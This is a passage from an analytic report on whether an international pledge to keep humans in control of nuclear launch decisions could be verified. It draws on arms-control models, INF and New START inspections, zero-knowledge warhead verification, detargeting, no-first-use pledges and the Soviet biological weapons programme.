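The formula also holds only if inspectors have a complete list of sites and recognise a violation when they see one. An *undeclared path*, a second route for a launch order that the state does not show to inspectors, would not be among the N sites. If inspectors have only an even chance of noticing a violation when they examine the right console, the 18 per cent falls to 9.

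Software makes sampling easier in one respect. If a military installs the same program at all 100 launch centres, any forbidden function in it will be present at the first site inspectors visit. They may still fail to recognise it, because testing a program cannot show everything it might do, and visiting more sites would not solve that problem.

### What openness costs the state that is checked

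Even poor odds of detection may deter a state that has little to gain from cheating and much to lose. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, express this in a model of two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. For the first state, keeping the deal is worthwhile if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring reveals an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the effort's cost. G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than under the punishment for cheating. S is the joint benefit of the deal, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, and δ reduces the value of anything that comes one period later. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain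 from cheating minus its cost.

Monitoring therefore does not have to be perfect, but it has to be better when cheating works quickly or would greatly change the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns at once when a state has succeeded in arming, which is too optimistic for launch software. A government that removed people from its launch procedure could keep this secret and keep collecting the deal's rewards, so deterrence would depend more on monitoring.

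A state can raise the chance of detection, τ, by admitting inspectors or reporting on its own activities. But the monitoring state may then learn things that would help it in a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

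Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. As a result, the United States never became confident that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal how weak its forces were. Since states can have reasons like these to refuse inspectors, a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

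The trade-off is worst when the forbidden item is small, quick to deploy, similar to permitted items and kept near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear explosive material with a ban on making it into weapons. Production is slow and requires large plants, of which there are few. Assembling weapons is quick, could take place at many military bases and could look like conventional explosives testing. A ban on assembly would therefore need much more intrusive inspections.

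Launch software is even harder to verify, because engineers can change it without moving any equipment and it runs in some of the most secret places a state has. Inspectors who confirmed that a duty officer must approve each launch might also learn where the officer sits, how orders arrive and how long they take. An adversary could use this information to plan a strike that cut off the leadership before it could retaliate, or to look for ways to hack the network. Governments that already doubt whether their forces would survive a first strike have the most to fear from revealing this information. In the model, though, the harm comes from what inspectors learn beyond compliance, so a method that revealed only whether the state was complying would make the trade-off milder.

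### Which technologies states have managed to control

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tested a related idea on 24 military technologies. They asked how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. States need closer monitoring when the uses look alike, but close monitoring exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

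| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: limits that states checked through their own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Satellites since the 1970s: talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of this table a "dead zone" for arms control. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose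 information and "create an unacceptable risk".

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because military and civilian systems differ mainly in hidden code and both sectors will use AI for almost everything. The historical evidence for the zone is fairly thin, since only five technologies fall in it. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that technology alone does not decide whether states cooperate.

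The study also left out communications systems, so it would have to be adapted to apply to nuclear command. An inspector of launch equipment would need to tell a system that requires a person from one that does not, and two consoles that look identical could differ in this respect. But a launch console has one use and no civilian counterpart, which makes it most like the production of nuclear material, for which governments did accept inspections. Governments accepted those inspections partly because an inspector at a reactor learns little about the rest of a country's forces, which would not be true of an inspector at a launch centre.

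Software for warning and planning is harder to verify because it can share satellites, data and commercial models with conventional forces and civilian companies. It therefore fits Vaynman and Volpe's description of the dead zone well, which is another reason to keep it out of a binding clause.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate observable conduct instead of what each side possesses. They acknowledge that others can then respond only after the damage is done. That is far too late if the conduct is a nuclear launch that no human ordered.

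### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic could combine these difficulties into a case against relying on any pledge of human control:

1. Compliance leaves no outward trace.
2. Inspections that could reveal compliance would expose secrets that no state will show.
3. A state can change what inspectors saw as soon as they leave.
4. Some states gain by breaking the pledge.
5. A pledge that nobody can check is worth little.

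If compliance left a trace, governments could monitor it from outside and might not need inspectors. If it doesn't, they depend on inspections, and the sceptic needs only one of the next two premises, that states will refuse inspections or that the results will be out of date at once. The fourth premise explains why checking matters, since weak checks are enough for a promise that nobody wants to break. The fifth is a judgement about policy, which someone could reject while accepting the other four.

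Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, makes a shorter, overlapping argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He argues that satellites could help verify earlier treaties by observing missile silos and submarine construction, but AI development happens indoors and mostly for civilian purposes. Inspectors would do little better, because they would need to see the code running on a computer, and a determined adversary could easily disguise its purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable" and that states should not rely on one.

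Lin thus supports the premise that compliance leaves no outward trace. His point about disguised code is that inspectors could be deceived during their visit, whereas the sceptic's third premise is about changes made afterwards. He does not argue that inspections would expose secrets. He does say that states would give up useful capabilities by accepting limits on AI, which resembles the fourth premise. But he also writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons, so states may have little temptation to break this particular pledge.

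He would probably not accept the fifth premise. He calls the existing national pledges "useful and helpful" but thinks they don't go far enough. He also thinks states can reduce the risks from their own systems without any agreement, for example by using AI only where people have time to review its output.

Lin's doubts are mainly about a different kind of agreement, one that would stop rivals from using AI to find and destroy each other's nuclear forces. A ban on software that tracks submarines, for example, would have to cover a lot of ordinary computing. A rule that no weapon can launch without a human act covers much less equipment, and disguised code matters less if a physical switch keeps the launch circuit open whatever the code does. Lin's conclusion covers both agreements, but his reasons are stronger for the ban on AI targeting. A sceptic of the human-control rule would have to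 rely more on undeclared paths and the secrecy of the equipment.

The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* goes further than the fifth premise and argues that a poorly verifiable agreement can do harm, because governments that overestimate the checks may feel safe and neglect other ways of dealing with the threat. In the worst case described by Heritage, a conservative think tank, the partner also has a record of deliberate cheating and the agreement significantly limits what the United States can do. A narrow pledge of human control would hardly limit a government that already intends to keep people in charge of launches, so that government would lose little if a rival cheated. A false sense of security would still be a danger, especially if leaders began to trust a rival's launch system because of a promise they could not check.

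## Treaties that limited weapons which could be counted

The sceptic's second premise is that inspections able to reveal compliance would expose secrets no state will show. This describes fairly well where the United States and the Soviet Union started. When they agreed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, the Soviets had rejected inspections for fear of espionage, so both sides relied on satellites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) traces how far the two states later moved from this position. By the summer of 1988, American inspectors were living beside a Soviet missile factory.

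### Watching the factory gate

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline of 1 June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Inspectors first checked the numbers that each side had declared, then watched crews destroy the missiles and confirmed that the bases had closed. They could also return at short notice. Nobody had to count what remained, because the treaty banned a whole class of missile and even one missile of that class was a violation.

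The Votkinsk plant, near the Ural mountains, was harder to verify. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and it still assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. One stage of the SS-25 looked much like a stage of the SS-20. Thirty American monitors lived nearby but did not enter the plant. They watched the perimeter with fence sensors or cameras, and anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a gate where they waited. They measured or weighed it and, if that was inconclusive, X-rayed it. Soviet monitors kept a similar watch on a plant in Magna, Utah.

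The Soviets could accept monitors at the factory gate because the monitors saw what left the factory but very little of what happened inside. Monitors at the gate of a launch centre would learn much less, because new software can arrive on a memory card or through an existing cable, and a launch order leaves as a signal.

Permanent monitoring at Votkinsk ended before the 2010 New START treaty. Russia agreed instead to give 48 hours' notice before any missile left the plant, so that American satellites could look for it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the United States tried to restore the monitors and Russia refused. Baker, drawing on the American chief negotiator's account, gives a different reason: the monitoring was expensive and not very useful.

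### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped in 2001, as the two sides had agreed at the start, and after that each side relied on its own intelligence. The United States first raised a suspected violation with Russia in 2013, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* traces the accusation through each State Department compliance report up to 2018.

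In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had hidden the missile's range. The treaty let a state test a missile from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia had fired this one from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500, so each test looked legal by itself. Russia replied that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed the launch canister to foreign military attachés. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at it.

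The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the country would not stay in a treaty "that is deliberately violated by Russia". The Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today* criticised the withdrawal for giving up the legal and political pressure on Russia to comply.

Baker tentatively counts the episode as a success for American monitoring, since intelligence did find the missile. That is fair, but Coats thought the programme had probably begun in the mid-2000s, so the discovery took years, and it did not bring Russia back into compliance. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that states should take such complaints to a treaty's consultative commission early and in private, before positions harden. The Americans did begin privately, but this did not resolve the dispute.

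A dispute over human control would probably resemble the one about the canister. The accused state could invite foreigners to look at a launch console, but they would not learn what its software does under conditions that nobody demonstrated.

### What inspectors added to satellites

New START limited weapons instead of banning a class of missile, so the two sides had to count them. Each could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Each could own up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Limiting the total made it harder to expand quickly, which lengthened the reversal time.

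Twice a year, each country declared its totals and the number of warheads at each base. It also had to notify the other when weapons moved or changed status. Every missile and heavy bomber had an identifying number, which inspectors could check against those notices. Baker points out that this much detail makes lying harder. Inspectors could disprove a false figure for one base by going there, whereas they would have to know about many bases to disprove a false national total.

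According to the State Department, ten of the eighteen inspections a year went to bases with deployed weapons and eight to sites that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end, keeping the contents under a soft cover. The inspectors could count the shapes under the cover without seeing what the warheads looked like.

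By early 2021 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. Inspections had stopped in spring 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia rejected American attempts to restart them in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. Russia stopped sending data but promised to stay within the limits, and the United States then withheld its own data.

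In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, and it could not certify that Russia was complying. That suspicion came from satellites and other national technical means, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Without inspectors, the United States had less precise information but could still rule out a large violation. If inspectors withdrew from launch centres, satellites could not rule out even the largest violation of a human-control pledge, a force that launches with no human act at all.

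The 1991 START I treaty allowed either side to suspend nearly all verification measures during an "operational dispersal", when it scattered its forces in a crisis to protect them from attack. Baker cites analysts who explain that neither country would accept restrictions on a step it might need for survival. Such a pause does little harm to a limit on missile numbers, since nobody can build a large force in a few days. But a pledge of human control matters most in a crisis, when governments would probably want the same right to suspend verification.

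New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently never answered the offer. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). The treaty still had no replacement in the week of the Shenzhen summit in November. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) reports that Trump wanted China to join a new treaty and that Beijing resisted because its arsenal is much smaller.

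### When the object itself is secret

Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile while soft covers hide them. A treaty that requires states to dismantle warheads needs a different method, because inspectors must confirm that the object in a container is a warhead and not a dummy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative expected in *Innovating Verification* (2014) that limits on smaller items would need new tools because such items are harder to count. Warheads are also hard to examine because their designs are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

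In July 1989, American physicists boarded the Soviet cruiser Slava in the Black Sea, near Yalta, and placed a gamma-ray detector on the launch tube of a cruise missile that carried a nuclear warhead. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had arranged the visit. Steve Fetter and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1990 that the readings showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential materials of a nuclear weapon. They estimated that the detector could have identified both from about four metres away, and argued that such a measurement reveals no detailed information about the warhead's design.

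Weapons laboratories were more cautious, because a full gamma-ray reading can reveal the exact composition of the plutonium and something about the material around it. They turned to the *information barrier*, a device that takes the reading inside a sealed box and shows only the answer to an agreed question. For example, a green light might mean that the container holds more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium.

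Both sides then have to trust the box. The host fears that it might leak the reading, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green every time. Once the box has measured a real warhead, the inspectors cannot take it home to examine it. One solution is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which ones to take apart. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into use.

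Such a box also checks only what the parties agreed to check. A plain lump of plutonium would pass the test above, even though it is not a warhead.

The United States and Britain rehearsed a monitored dismantlement in 2010 and 2011. One team played the host, who owned the warheads, and another played the monitors. They disagreed about authentication, the checks monitors use to confirm that equipment is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. The monitors had not expected to justify these checks, or their opinions on which equipment to use. The hosts wanted an equal say, because a mishandled check could make a compliant country appear to be cheating. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which summarises a review by Los Alamos scientists, the hosts' questions felt "intrusive and controlling". When the monitors rebuffed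 them, the hosts became less confident that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate. Rivals checking each other's launch systems would begin with less goodwill and more to lose than these close allies had in an exercise.

### Comparing warheads without learning about them

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a method of verifying warheads that never records their secret design. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a *zero-knowledge proof*, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a container holds the same kind of object as a reference warhead. Inspectors can choose the reference, for instance from a deployed missile, where a state is unlikely to keep a dummy.

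The method uses a beam of neutrons and detectors in which neutrons leave small bubbles. Inspectors can count the bubbles without any electronics. The steps are:

1. The two sides agree on the total that every detector should show at the end, say 1,000 bubbles.
2. The host knows roughly how many bubbles each detector will gain behind each part of a real warhead. In secret, it loads each detector beforehand with the number that will bring the total to 1,000.
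3. The host prepares two sets of detectors in this way. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
4. The beam passes through both objects, and the inspectors count the bubbles.

The example below uses invented numbers and three detectors. The fake differs from a real warhead only in front of detector B, where it lets more neutrons through.

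| Detector | Secret preload | Real warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,150 |
| C | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

Counts vary by chance, typically by about √1,000, or 32 bubbles. A total of 1,150 differs from 1,000 by nearly five times that amount, so the inspectors would notice it. If the object is real, they see three numbers close to 1,000 and cannot work out the 300, 550 and 800 behind them. The size of the chance variation does not help them either, provided the host's preloads vary randomly in the same way as neutron counts. The sum of two such counts with averages of 450 and 550 follows exactly the same distribution as the sum of two with averages of 200 and 800.

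The host could try to cheat by loading detector B with 300 bubbles in the set meant for the fake, so that the fake's 700 would bring the total to 1,000. But the inspectors may put that set behind the reference warhead, which would add 550 bubbles and bring the total to 850. The host guesses right half the time, so if the inspectors run the test five times with fresh detectors, the chance that it guesses right every time is 1 in 32. A wrong guess also reveals some of the host's secret, because the incorrect totals depend on how the two objects differ.

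Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations, and a laboratory experiment published in 2016 used arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads. The method proves only that two objects match, so if the reference is a dummy, matching dummies will pass.

A warhead suits this test because its shape and materials determine what it is. Cryptographers can also prove that two copies of a program are identical, but identical copies can behave differently when connected to different equipment.

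### A model for AI treaties

Baker reviewed this history, mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, to see whether states could verify treaties on AI. He looked at agreements not to acquire nuclear weapons, American and Soviet (later Russian) limits on existing ones, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, the strongest monitoring system in wide use has had no known major failure. The sensor network that monitors nuclear tests, for example, detected all six of North Korea's known explosions.

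A weaker inspection system failed in Iraq. Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly checked the nuclear sites that governments had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb in a secret programme, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. A state could exploit the same gap by keeping an undeclared path for launch orders. Governments responded to Iraq's programme with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to see almost any location in a country. States sign it voluntarily, and many have not. Inspectors still depend largely on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

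The good record also rests on few attempts to cheat. Baker acknowledges that the public would not know about a violation that stayed secret, and that the Additional Protocol is nearly untested against hidden weapons programmes. He knows of no state that has tried to build a secret plant for nuclear material while bound by the Protocol. Perhaps the system deters cheating, or perhaps the countries that accepted it simply did not want to cheat.

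He is optimistic about AI treaties on two conditions. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without revealing secrets. States would also have to start with a limited system that is flexible enough to grow. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

Baker is discussing the training of large AI models, which takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Inspectors could count those chips much as they count missiles, but software that approves a launch order could run on one ordinary computer, so counting chips would not find it. His advice to start small is easier to apply to nuclear launch systems. Two governments could begin with the launch equipment for a single type of missile and leave warning systems and headquarters for later.

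### What launch systems share with missiles

Inspectors and satellites could check these treaties because of a few properties of the weapons. A nuclear command system has some of them, mostly in its equipment:

| Property | How it helped | Does a command system share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate objects | Inspectors could count missiles and read their numbers | Partly: consoles, keys and switches, but not software |
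| Visible size | Satellites could see silos, submarines and bombers | No: the relevant parts are small and indoors |
| Known locations | Each side listed its bases | Partly: fixed launch centres, but not mobile or secret command posts |
| Slow production | A large violation took months or years | For new equipment, usually; for software, no |

A state might be able to declare its secret command posts without giving its rival every location at once. In *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (Göttsche and Glaser), Sébastien Philippe proposes that a state hand over a full declaration in a secure form at the start and reveal its contents gradually as confidence grows. If a state declared a list of command posts this way, it could not secretly change the list later, but it could still leave a post off from the beginning.

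The speed of software changes is a more serious obstacle. The IAEA sets its inspection intervals by how long a state would need to turn a given material into a weapon, so it visits every one, three or twelve months. By the same rule, inspectors would have to check launch software every few minutes if a state had a replacement ready, and only equipment that stayed at the console could check that often.

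Göttsche and Glaser also recommend that the next international exercise focus on showing that a place contains no nuclear weapons, which they consider the most urgent and immediately useful task. A ban on automatic launch equipment also requires a state to show that something is absent. Inspectors searching for warheads can look for uranium or plutonium, since every warhead contains one or the other, but a device that bypasses the launch crew could be a few lines of code, a radio receiver or a length of wire, and no detector responds to all of them.

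On this record, the second premise is too strong. States that had refused all inspections later let their rivals live outside a missile factory and count the warheads on missiles ready for launch. This took about two decades of negotiation. Methods for examining the warheads themselves have taken longer and have not yet been used in any treaty. None of these solutions required inspectors to know the secret. They could count the warheads on a missile, for example, without learning how the warheads were designed. At a launch centre, however, inspectors would have to check the route by which an order arrives, which is also what an attacker would most like to know. A switch that a person must physically close would be easier to inspect, because a state could let inspectors test it without showing them the network behind it.

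## Pledges about targeting, first use and other conduct

Inspectors under the INF Treaty and New START checked which weapons a state had. A promise of human control concerns how a state operates its weapons. Governments have made promises about conduct since the 1960s, usually without inspections, and archives, defectors and officials have since revealed whether governments kept some of those promises.

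### A setting in the missile's computer

On 14 January 1994, in Moscow, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would "detarget" their long-range nuclear missiles by 30 May. They said in their declaration (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) that the two countries would stop operating their forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". Detargeting is a close precedent for a promise of human control because the presidents agreed to change only a setting in the launch computers.

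A strategic missile can fly to any of several targets stored in those computers. Until 1994, US crews routinely kept their missiles set to a target from the war plan. The White House (1994) said that three of the four types of US missile would now hold no targeting information. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so crews would set it to a point in the ocean. The White House reported only one thing about Russia's measures, that Moscow had described them as comparable.

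*Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (Blair, 1997) gives a fuller account of the Russian side. It is testimony to a House subcommittee by a Brookings Institution specialist on nuclear command. The Russian military had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan", but the missiles still held their wartime targets in memory. One order from Moscow over a computer network called Signal-A could restore those targets to every silo-based missile in ten seconds. Blair also believed that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, whereas an American one would land in the ocean.

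General Igor Sergeyev, who had commanded Russia's missile forces, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that retargeting most missiles would take minutes. He also said that neither side had any system of verification and that they relied "on total confidence to one another". The interview is reproduced in the debate on the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997).

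Detargeting closely fits the sceptic's first three premises. Satellite images cannot show which target a computer is set to. An inspector who read the computer's memory would learn part of the war plan, and the reading would be out of date as soon as Moscow sent a new order. The day after the deadline, the Defense Department (1994) conceded that nobody could "actively" verify the change. Russia did not let outside observers confirm the new settings, according to The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort*.

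The change may still have reduced one danger, since an American missile launched by mistake would no longer hit Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reports that supporters of the agreement made this argument about both countries' missiles. But if Blair was right, Russia's detargeting gave Americans no such protection, even though both governments could truthfully say they had detargeted.

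American leaders claimed much more than this. Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, entered into the House debate record a list of 130 occasions when Clinton had assured the public that Russian missiles no longer threatened them. The list also quoted Vice President Gore on "the taking of Russian missiles off alert", which had not happened, and the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, who said that detargeting had "eliminated the risk to us of an accidental launch". Weldon wanted more money for missile defence, so he had a reason to attack these claims. But Ronald Dellums, the Democrat who opposed his amendment on technical grounds, agreed that Congress was asking the President to verify "some things we cannot verify". The episode is a good example of the false sense of security that Heritage warned about.

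Blair also testified that the Russian General Staff could launch land-based missiles itself from war rooms near Moscow, bypassing the missile crews, and that Soviet engineers had tested a link in the early 1980s that would have let political leaders launch some missiles, bypassing the General Staff as well. Neither arrangement would break a promise about authorising use, because people would still make the decision. But both would breach the sample clause set out earlier, which requires a second physical act by the crew. If the General Staff still has this equipment, Russia would have to change it before accepting the clause.

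### Promises not to strike first

China promised on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and the wording of that promise has not changed. Outsiders could not see what its leaders intended, but for decades its forces supported the promise because they were poorly suited to a first strike. China had few long-range missiles, and Western analysts believed that it stored most of its warheads separately. That evidence has weakened because China has built hundreds of new silos since about 2020, and SIPRI wrote in 2024 that it believed China had put some warheads on high alert for the first time.

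The Soviet Union made a similar promise in June 1982, in a message from Leonid Brezhnev to the UN General Assembly. Historians can compare this promise with military papers because West Germany took over the East German army's files in 1990. Its defence ministry reviewed about 25,000 documents on war planning in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The ministry's report, reprinted in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1992), found that many of the alliance's exercises had included nuclear strikes, either as a surprise first blow or as a response. In a 1980 exercise, Soviet and East German forces planned with some 840 tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. In 1983, a year after the promise, the alliance's commander told officers that a future war compelled them to consider "the entire arsenal of weapons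 of mass destruction".

It is unclear from the files whether the promise was empty from the start. The ministry found no further operational plans for nuclear use in the exercise papers for some time after 1981, and the next ones date from 1988. A Czechoslovak report on an exercise in May 1989, printed by Mastny and Byrne (2005), describes staff officers recovering "somewhat lost practical skills" in directing nuclear strikes. Both details suggest that the alliance practised nuclear war less in the years after the promise. However, the gap in the plans may instead be due to incomplete files, because East German officials had destroyed many of their papers and former officials said that the Soviets never showed their allies the real war plans.

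The National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005) cites two documents for Soviet plans to use nuclear weapons first. Both date from the 1970s, so they cannot show that Moscow broke its 1982 no-first-use pledge. A war plan also does not prove that leaders meant to attack. The Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe* found no evidence of such an intention in an older Warsaw Pact plan.

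A CIA study published by the National Security Archive (2025) casts more doubt on the Soviet promise because it covers the years after 1982. Drawing partly on secret Warsaw Pact writings, CIA analysts described a Soviet doctrine with "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". They thought new American missiles in Europe, which could reach their targets quickly, gave Moscow another reason to strike once it judged NATO was about to use nuclear weapons.

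The main gap in a no-first-use pledge is *pre-emption*, which means striking an enemy who seems about to strike. A leader who does this can claim self-defense, but may be wrong about what the enemy was going to do. For example, East German spies obtained NATO's actual war plans, which were essentially defensive. But according to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*, East German and Soviet leaders read them as cover for a coming first strike.

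Foreign analysts did have some evidence at the time, because armies have to practise. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, concludes that Soviet exercises consistently showed an intention to "go first and go big" with nuclear strikes. Some American analysts nevertheless persuaded themselves that the Soviets would act differently in a real war. The study adds that by 1982 the two sides' nuclear signalling had moved to less visible kinds of exercise. A state's exercises could also hint at changes in human control, for example if missile crews stopped taking part, but a rival would have to notice the change and interpret it correctly.

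Russia openly dropped its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not have to move any weapons to do so. Blair traces the change to a draft military doctrine of May 1992, which the government confirmed in November 1993. Russia's conventional army had become much weaker, and the government planned to rely on nuclear weapons instead.

### Tactical weapons withdrawn without a treaty

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and dismantle all its ground forces' tactical nuclear weapons and remove those on surface ships and attack submarines (Klotz, Koch and Miller, *Unfinished Business*, 2011). Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later by promising to destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to move naval weapons ashore into central storage. Yeltsin reaffirmed the Soviet promises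 in January 1992.

These steps, known as the presidential nuclear initiatives, involved no treaty and no inspections. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, credit them with deep cuts in tactical weapons and note that a president can take such steps without asking the legislature. According to Koch (2018), the US stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, its largest reduction in so short a time, although the initiatives were not the only cause.

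Koch considers it uncertain how far Moscow carried out its side. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that the two governments never agreed on data and declared only proportions. If a government announces that it has destroyed half its warheads of some type but doesn't say how many it began with, nobody else can work out how many remain.

Outsiders had better evidence that weapons were withdrawn than that they were dismantled. Sailors and host governments could see weapons leaving ships and overseas bases, but no foreigner watched Russian technicians take the warheads apart. Withdrawal was also easier to reverse. A navy can return a stored warhead to a ship in days or weeks, while replacing a dismantled one requires a working production line.

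The United States limited its naval promise to "normal circumstances", which reserved the right to redeploy the weapons in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. The detargeting agreement is similarly limited to how the two forces operate "day-to-day". Britain also detargeted its missiles, and its defence secretary told Parliament in June 1995 that they had not been "routinely targeted" since 30 May 1994 (Hansard, 1995). All three governments remained free to act differently in an emergency, and a promise of human control with the same limit would not apply in an emergency, when it would be needed.

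### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapon, so it is not strictly a promise about conduct, but governments agreed to it without any inspections. The work it forbids happens indoors and resembles lawful work. States may keep dangerous microbes for protective or peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory is legal can depend on what its directors intend. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

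Soviet leaders signed the convention and then expanded their weapons programme. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city near the Ural mountains, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

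Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992. In 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims at Sverdlovsk had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The Soviet Union had hidden a very large violation for well over a decade. A device that let a computer send a launch order would involve far fewer people, and so fewer potential defectors, and it might leave no sign until it failed. The case also weakens the argument that other states would surely hear about a serious violation, because even 66 deaths had not settled whether one had occurred.

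### Making a lower alert level visible

In May 1997, at a ceremony in Paris, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly corrected him, saying Russia would only stop targeting those countries. Inspectors could have verified the removal of warheads but not the change in targeting. Yevgeny Primakov, the foreign minister, still hinted at talks on removing the warheads, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Yeltsin promises detarget nuclear missiles*.

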